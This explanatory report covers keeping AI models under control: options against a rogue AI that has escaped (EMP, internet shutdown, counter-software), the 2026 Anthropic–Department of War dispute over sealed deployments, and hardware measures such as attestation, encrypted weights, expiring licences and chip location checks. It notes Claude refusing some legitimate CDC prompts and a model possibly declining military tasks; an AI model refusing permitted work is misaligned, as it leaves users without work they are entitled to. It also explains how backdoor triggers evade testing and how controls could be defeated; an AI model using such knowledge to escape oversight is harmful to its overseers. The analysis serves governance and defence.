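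The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows can reduce the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the electricity grid that people depend on failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

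Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. One way to do this is to attack the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. But other computers keep local records, so most lookups would probably work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

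Physically disconnecting the network would be slower. There are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though some would take other routes. The AI would still be on every machine it had already reached, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would also lose systems they rely on.

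The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find the AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative. The defending software could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But software independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control, and restrictions to prevent that could make it too weak.

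Vermeer concludes that existing global tools for stopping a running AI are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put prevention first. His analysis is preliminary and depends heavily on how clever he assumes the AI to be. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, which he says are probably essential to any strategy. Where authorities know which machines to target, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. There are fewer places to search for the largest models, which run well only on specialised hardware, than for a model small enough to fit on a laptop, which could be almost anywhere.

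## Who controls a model inside a sealed military network?

When armed forces run a model inside their own sealed network, the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. The developer still influences how the model behaves, because it trained the model and will train the next version. Both points emerged in American courts in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI meanwhile signed an agreement with the same department under which OpenAI keeps running part of the system.

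### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department had access to special versions, called Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these versions had weaker safeguards than the commercial service. Commercial Claude has software that monitors for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent in Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

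Anthropic also had a usage policy, but it was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it on the department. The department's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process and received a Top Secret clearance.

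In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

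Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, though the department would keep using Claude for up to six months.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes a cloud-only deployment, with no models on edge devices. OpenAI decides which safety software to use, runs it, and can update the classifiers. Its security-cleared engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

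OpenAI says these arrangements protect three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language it published is looser. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The policy cited in the contract, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban such weapons. As Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out, the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot open to interpretation.

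OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they change later, and that OpenAI could terminate the contract after a breach. But if the department concludes that a weapon already complies with the directive, the published clause gives OpenAI little basis to object. Much therefore depends on where the model runs. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, and the contract covers only the cloud.

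### From analysis to strike

The argument has some force, because an enemy can jam a drone's connection, and a weapon that has to make its own decisions can't stop working whenever that happens. Anthropic nevertheless rejected the distinction between cloud and edge, according to a report in The Atlantic that Transformer quotes. The Atlantic's writer called it "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can reach distant data centres through mesh networks, in which devices pass on one another's traffic. Armed forces have good reason to keep drones connected, because the most capable models are in the data centres.

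Suppose an army wants to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. The work might be divided as follows.

| Step | Where the software can run | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search images and intercepted messages for launchers | Data centre | The search stops |
| Choose which launchers to attack | Data centre | Drones keep the last list they received |
| Approve the attack | A person decides, or software skips this step | Approval waits, unless nobody has to give it |
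| Assign drones and plan routes | Data centre or field headquarters | Headquarters uses simpler software |
| Recognise the launcher and steer into it | Drone | The drone continues alone |

Only the last step has to happen on the drone. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and a remote model takes two seconds to receive a picture and reply, the drone travels 60 metres before the reply arrives. That delay is too long for steering, but it doesn't matter for choosing a target 20 minutes earlier. The software on the drone can also run on modest hardware. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that recognise targets with a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. Another drone used there, the Bumblebee, can finish an attack by itself once a person has selected the target.

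If a model in a data centre selected the target instead, the same drone could carry out an attack that nobody had approved, without a frontier model on board. OpenAI's claim therefore holds for a weapon that must find and choose new targets after losing its connection, but not for a system that chooses targets in the cloud and leaves only the final approach to the drone. Anthropic's description is closer to how such a system would probably work.

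OpenAI's classifiers would have trouble detecting whether a person had reviewed the model's output before an attack. In the example, OpenAI's service receives a request to rank possible launchers and returns a list. The request looks the same whether an officer studies the list for an hour or a program sends it straight to the drones. A source familiar with the AI companies' negotiations told The Verge, in remarks also quoted by Transformer, that classifiers couldn't confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack. The source added that OpenAI wouldn't be allowed to block an action that the government had judged legal.

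The timing of requests might hint at how a unit approves attacks, for instance if results from one strike led to a new target list within seconds. OpenAI would see this only if both steps went through its service. Its cleared staff could learn more by asking the unit, provided they work closely enough with it.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The department's formal case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with the company. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would be depending on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a court declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut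 it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, states that once Claude is running in the military's classified systems, Anthropic has no access to it, can't see how people use it, and can't disable or alter it. Nor can the company operate the classifiers or other monitoring software. In June 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw two hosted models from every customer within hours, but it couldn't have withdrawn a copy inside a sealed network.

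Anthropic can't send the department a small patch, as a software company would. It has to train a new model, and the department and its cloud suppliers test the replacement before using it. Until then the weights stay the same, so the model can't drift by itself in the way Michael had feared.

The government didn't rebut this evidence. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government later told the California court that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". It still feared that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly altered.

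The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes a better argument for the government than Michael's original one. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. An army that builds its planning around one company's model does depend on that company for improvements, whatever happens to the copy it already has.

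### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The outcome turned largely on their wording.

The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the law was about covert acts, and that an American supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and hadn't given it a chance to respond beforehand.

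Lin had strong evidence that the government didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

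The second law, section 4713 of title 41, covers the risk that anyone, not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under this law while it heard the case. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

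On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review, Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The department could therefore make what the court called a clean break, without reviewing its uses of Claude one by one. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not over the company's public statements.

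Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means, but Lin was describing a model already in use, whereas Katsas was describing training. A refusal learned in training is part of the model's weights and works without any connection to the developer. Each new version therefore gives the developer another opportunity to add restrictions, which is close to what the government argued in California.

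Restrictions can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. The episode supports Katsas's point that a supplier's choices can stop a model from doing what a user needs, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a military system.

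Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the Washington case. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority's reading is broad. National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. It also seems to cover OpenAI, which runs and updates classifiers on a live service and so has more power to interfere with an operation than Anthropic had. The department signed with OpenAI anyway, so its main objection to Anthropic was evidently not technical. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff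 that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the case is pending, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defence work. But Lin struck down Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

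### What testing can find in a new version

If the developer's remaining influence comes through new versions, the department's protection is to test them before use. Suppose a problem shows up in a share *p* of prompts and the testers try *n* prompts chosen at random. Then:

*chance of seeing the problem at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If a new version refuses one in every 100 military requests, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one refusal. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only in response to a rare phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 tests have a 1 per cent chance of triggering the misbehaviour, and reaching 95 per cent would take about three million. Testers choose their prompts deliberately, which helps them find refusals in important tasks but does little to help them find a phrase they can't guess.

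Testing is therefore a good way to address the concern that persuaded the D.C. Circuit, that Claude might decline a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. It is much less effective against deliberate poisoning, the danger the government emphasised in California. Lin noted that the department never explained in its record why its tests would be insufficient. The department could have said that tests may miss deliberate poisoning, but that would have applied equally to OpenAI or any other supplier.

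A sealed network makes poisoning harder to exploit, since Anthropic couldn't send the rare phrase to the model. The phrase would have to appear in the department's own prompts or in a document an analyst gave the model. The department can also reject a suspicious new version and keep using the old one, which won't change, but it would then fall behind as other models improved.

### A barrier against monitoring too

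The separation that stopped Anthropic from interfering with Claude also stopped it from checking whether the department respected Anthropic's two prohibitions. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have learned of it only from a partner company, a journalist or a whistleblower.

Asking questions was almost the only form of monitoring that Anthropic had left. According to Michael, one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied software to the department. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection. The department still cited the incident as a sign of hostility.

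A contract can also restore a dependence that the technical design removed. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. If his account is right, a commander might have had to call a private company during an attack. A government could reasonably refuse this condition, even though Anthropic couldn't have stopped Claude from doing the task if nobody had called.

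The table compares Claude Gov with OpenAI's terms and with an open-weight model that the department runs itself.

| What the developer can do | Claude Gov | OpenAI's terms | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See prompts | No | Its classifiers can, and perhaps its cleared staff | No |
| Block a request | No | Yes, as far as the contract allows | No |
| Stop the model | No | Probably, by closing the service | No |
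| Shape the next version | Yes | Yes | Only if the department adopts it |

The OpenAI column is based on OpenAI's own description of its deal. The deal gives OpenAI more information than Anthropic had, but it requires a live connection between the department's work and software that OpenAI controls. A department that wants no developer to be able to interfere with an operation would choose an arrangement from one of the other two columns, and would have to do its own monitoring.

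The department already has some of the means to allow outside oversight. Claude Gov records risk scores, and the department could let an inspector general or a congressional committee examine them without giving Anthropic any access. Neither would need the power to stop Claude during an operation. Whether they learned anything would depend on how good the scores were and whether the department handed over all of them. The people under inspection would also keep the records, which is a problem with inspecting any offline machine.

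### Other sealed systems

Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, which can run its Gemini models on the customer's premises. Here too, the customer is protected from interference, and the developer cannot see how the model is used. The customer may depend on its supplier even more than the department did on Anthropic, since Google provides the cloud software as well as the model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model can be fairly simple if another company owns the platform around it, but replacing a sealed cloud means moving the data and applications that run on it.

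A service such as Amazon Bedrock can give ordinary businesses part of the same separation, though new model versions are far easier to deliver to it than to an isolated military site.

Open-weight models leave the developer with the least influence. EdgeRunner trained one of OpenAI's further for soldiers, and a military customer with the right staff could do the same to remove refusals it didn't want. No supplier could then withhold the model or add restrictions to it. The customer would still have to check the original weights for hidden behaviour, and would usually have a less capable model than those whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

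## Can scattered installations be kept under central control?

An overseer can keep some control over a distant installation if it can withhold something the installation needs, such as a decryption key or a fresh licence. Companies already use many of the necessary components in data centres, but these components work much less well on an offline machine whose owner wants to escape control. They also don't restrict an open-weight model unless the chips themselves enforce the rules.

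*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' records and physical inspections get the top rating. Off-switches built into chips still need years of research and development.

### Attestation

Attestation lets an overseer check from a distance what software a machine is running. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and a typical version has four steps:

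1. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint, since changing one character of the software produces a different hash.
2. The overseer sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording of an old one.
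4. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

Nvidia (2026) offers a similar service, Fleet Intelligence, to owners of its data-centre chips. A small program on each server collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail, daily or on request. The service works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older H100. The expected values cover the firmware, the software built into the chip, so a pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not which AI model it is running.

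Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests from Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple publishes the hashes of the server software in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before sending a request, the device checks that the server's software appears in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. The software deletes the request after answering, and Apple's staff cannot log in to read it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software to check whether it does what Apple claims.

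Apple built the system to keep the operator from seeing users' data, so Apple's server has to pass a check by the user's phone. An overseer could reverse the roles by having a developer or inspector check a customer's server, and the approved software might store every conversation instead of deleting it. Attestation only establishes which software is running, so whoever draws up the list of approved software decides whether the system protects users' privacy or lets an outsider watch them.

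A program on the list passes the check even if it has a dangerous fault. The list also has to allow for slow updates. If a truck misses two updates while out of contact, the overseer has to either accept the old version or lock out a legitimate user.

### Local filters and logs

An offline installation can run its own classifiers and store its conversations for someone to collect later. Attestation can confirm that the classifiers and the logging software were running when the overseer last checked.

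Engineers have long made logs hard to alter unnoticed by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Whenever the installation is connected to the overseer, it sends the latest hash, signed by the chip. After that, the local administrator can't change earlier entries without an inspector noticing. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the conversations.

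Logs are easier to store than to review. If a unit handles 1,000 conversations a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, 90 days of logs come to 1.8 GB, which fits on a memory stick. But if a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of those 90,000 conversations and a person spends five minutes on each flagged one, the false alarms alone take 75 hours to check. Misuse could also be three months old by the time anyone sees it.

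A willing customer could adopt these logging measures now with ordinary software, but an unwilling one could delete the whole log. The inspector would know that records were missing but not what they contained, and the loss may have an innocent explanation, such as an accident that destroyed a field unit's disk. The customer will also worry about who reads the logs. One solution is to encrypt them so that opening them takes both the customer's key and the inspector's, though either party could then block an investigation by withholding its key.

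### Encrypted weights

A developer can use attestation to control an installation by requiring it before the weights can be decrypted. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and keeps the key. When the installation starts, it sends its attestation to the developer's server, which checks the attestation and returns the key in a form that only those chips can decrypt. The chips then decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read, a technique called confidential computing. Anyone who copies the disk gets only the encrypted weights. At an air-gapped site, a technician can take the attestation to the developer and bring back the key.

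Commercial cloud services already use confidential computing, but large models need a protected area that spans many chips. Citing earlier research, Ansari reports that Nvidia's version didn't yet cover several chips working together, though the company had said a later generation would. On a single 80 GB chip, a developer could protect a compressed copy of Qwen3.8 27B but not Mistral Large 4, which needs fourteen such chips.

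A more lasting problem is that the customer has the machine. Cloud services mainly use confidential computing to protect a customer's data from the cloud company and from other customers. A developer that ships weights to a customer needs protection from the machine's owner, who can study it in private for months. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's SGX, an early system for protecting software from the computer it runs on. A developer can fix some flaws with an update, but if the cryptography built into a chip becomes obsolete, somebody has to replace the chip. Ansari also warns that protection designed for data centres may fail in edge devices. Every unit carries the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only one.

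Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' safeguards do, because no hardware can prevent it altogether. That is a sensible standard for protecting logs, and for dealing with customers that don't want to lose their supplier. It protects model weights less well, because someone may copy them before the tampering is discovered.

### Licences that expire

Encryption controls whether a model can start, but it doesn't stop the model once the weights are in memory. For that, the developer can issue a licence, which is a signed message with an end date. The serving software stops the model when that date passes unless the developer has sent a new licence, so the developer can stop the model without reaching the machine. Attestation and encrypted weights make it harder for the customer to run the model with software that ignores the date.

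Two quantities describe the trade-off:

*longest run after revocation = length of licence*

*shortest survival without contact = length of licence − time between renewals*

With a seven-day licence renewed daily, a revoked installation stops within seven days even if it is offline. A legitimate installation that loses its connection keeps running for at least six more days, because its last renewal was no more than a day earlier.

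| Length of licence | Renewal | A revoked installation stops within | A legitimate one survives at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hourly | 1 day | 23 hours |
| 7 days | Daily | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | Daily | 30 days | 29 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days, by courier | 90 days | 60 days |

A medical team in an earthquake zone might be out of contact for two weeks and would want a licence that lasts at least 30 days, while a regulator that has just learned that a model has a dangerous ability would want licences to expire within an hour. Even a seven-day licence would give someone misusing the model a long time, since a laptop that generates only 20 tokens a second can produce about 12 million tokens in a week.

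No single licence length suits both a broken link and one that somebody has unplugged, because the software can't tell them apart. An overseer can reduce the problem by giving a narrow model, such as one for translation, a longer licence than a general one. It can also let a commander extend an expired licence once, with a permanent record that the inspector will see. A licence could also be limited by computations instead of days. It would last longer in a unit that rarely used the model, but could run out sooner in an emergency, when people use it most.

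The server that issues licences is a weak point. If it fails, engineers have six days to repair it before legitimate installations begin to stop, assuming seven-day licences renewed daily. With one-hour licences renewed every ten minutes, they have 50 minutes. An attacker who kept the server offline for long enough could stop every installation, and one who stole its signing key could keep revoked installations running. A developer can reduce the risk from theft by dividing the key among five organisations and requiring three signatures, but any three of them could then stop every installation by withholding their signatures. Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory among the open problems of such schemes.

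All of this applies to a model whose developer controls the weights. Someone with an open-weight model can run it with software that requires no licence. To prevent that, the licence requirement would have to be built into the chip, which would then run nothing without a licence, including a hospital's scan-reading software.

Ansari describes two designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which switches off an essential piece of circuitry when its authorisation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up half a per cent of an H100's transistors. The other design slows an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but making such a lock withstand a determined owner is much harder. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development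 and another four years before the chips are widespread. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

### Location from signal delay

A developer may be willing to renew a licence only in certain countries, and a government may want to know whether an exported chip has left its permitted destination. An internet address is weak evidence of location. Signal delay is better evidence because no signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the hardware can be.

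Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

*greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds*

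If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in southern China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down its location.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, or it could be nearby on a busy network. The overseer can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, but the test can only show that a chip is near a server, not that it is far away. This is a serious limitation for mobile units. A reply through a satellite in high geostationary orbit takes at least 480 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth, and an air-gapped machine can't reply at all.

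The method is nearly ready for connected data centres. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s, and Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

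The location feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia first presented as an optional service that customers install themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an optional service was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. At the time, the software covered over 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's total.

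Nvidia says customers will use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Commerce Department. It will also keep sending people to check. American prosecutors allege, however, that a smuggling ring used dummy servers to deceive auditors (The Next Web, 2026). A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro has pleaded not guilty in that case. An authenticated reply from the chip would be harder to fake than a server's appearance.

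TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it remotely. It also doesn't reveal which model the chip runs.

### The dispute over built-in switches

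Fleet Intelligence can read data from a chip but can't disable it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's insistence that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, because foreign customers might not buy chips that an American company or government could turn off.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* also warns that attackers could exploit a built-in mechanism to locate or disable chips. Chipmakers sell the same products to American and allied customers, so a flaw could expose those countries' armed forces and infrastructure. This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch but a weaker one against software that only reports a location, though the location of a military computer can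 be sensitive too.

Foreign governments also object that whoever controls the switch gains power over every country that depends on the chips. Ansari considers this objection more serious than the technical obstacles. A foreign army whose chips really contained a switch would have more reason to fear a shutdown during an operation than the US Department of War had with Claude. One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

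Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that smuggled systems would be hard to keep working because Nvidia wouldn't support or repair them. Withdrawing support is a weak form of control, because it could degrade a large data centre over months but wouldn't stop a few racks within a week. Smugglers' customers evidently accept this risk, since a Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

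### The Chip Security Act

American legislation has moved towards checking the location of chips and away from shutting them off remotely. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a milder bill that didn't compel companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

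In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Location checks based on signal delay would qualify, as would regular on-site audits or statements from a reliable company that it still controls all the chips. The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It exempts chips in the United States and those not designed or marketed for AI data centres, such as the chips in most phones, laptops and drones.

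The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill included the Act by November, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, a position that is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires it of some customers.

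Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would also have two years to study stronger measures, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. It could then take up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026 on those terms, exported chips might not need the stronger measures until the end of 2030.

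## Which arrangement survives failure, attack and theft better?

Running a model at several sites keeps it available when one site breaks down or is destroyed in an attack, but it also gives thieves more copies of the weights to target. Two or three independent sites can handle nearly all ordinary breakdowns, while the risk of theft rises with every added site.

### What an extra site adds

Suppose an operator has *n* sites, each works a share *a* of the time, they fail independently, and any one of them could serve all the users. Then:

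*chance that at least one site is working = 1 − (1 − a)^n*

The risk of theft follows the same pattern. If *q* is the chance that someone steals the weights from a particular site within a year:

*chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

The table assumes that each site works 99 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft.

| Sites | Time per year with no site working | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
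|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 days | 1% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 2% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 3% |
| 10 | Practically none | 9.6% |
| 50 | Practically none | 39.5% |

Sites beyond the third add almost nothing to availability. Engineers can end an outage, but nobody can get stolen weights back, so the risk of theft builds up over time. The chance of at least one theft over five years is about 5 per cent with one site and 92 per cent with 50.

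The availability figures assume a lot of spare hardware. If either of two sites must be able to serve everyone, the operator has to buy twice the hardware that the load requires. Five sites, any four of which can carry the full load, need only a quarter more. If each site is available 99 per cent of the time, the five would fall short of full capacity for about 8.6 hours a year, and most users would still get an answer then.

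The availability formula doesn't apply to a site whose users can't switch to another one. A ministry with an air-gapped rack depends on that rack alone, no matter how many other ministries have one. If 50 ministries each have a rack that works 99 per cent of the time, there is a 39.5 per cent chance at any given moment that at least one ministry has no model, though it is almost impossible that all 50 are without one.

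### Why sites fail together

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and most regions have several "availability zones", each with one or more data centres of its own. The zones are meant to fail independently. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a software fault in Northern Virginia, the largest region, caused an outage of about 15 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop.

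AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the disruption to a program that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. As a precaution, AWS ran three independent copies of the program in three zones. One copy fell behind and applied an old list of addresses over a newer one that a second copy had already applied. The second copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which removed the database's main address. None of the copies could repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

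They restored the address after about two and a half hours, but other services took until the following afternoon to recover. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them and was overwhelmed when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. Machines already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones. An operator with a model already loaded into memory could probably have kept serving some users, but might not have been able to add capacity.

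Some of the effects spread beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, who logged in a common way couldn't run queries in any region, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. A customer with Redshift machines on three continents could have lost the use of all of them. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use the copies.

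If a shared component is out of action for a share *c* of the time and takes every site down with it, the availability formula becomes:

*availability = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − a)^n]*

One such failure a year, lasting 14.5 hours, would limit availability to 99.83 per cent, no matter how many sites there were. Two sites that failed independently would have higher combined availability, even if each worked only 96 per cent of the time.

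Installations of the same model usually share serving software and often a login system or a licence server. They also share the weights, so a flaw in the model affects every copy. Operators can contain software faults by updating a few sites at a time. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide because other regions could have had the same failure. A login failure elsewhere wouldn't affect an air-gapped site, but the site would still have any fault that came with its last update.

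### Theft from the weakest site

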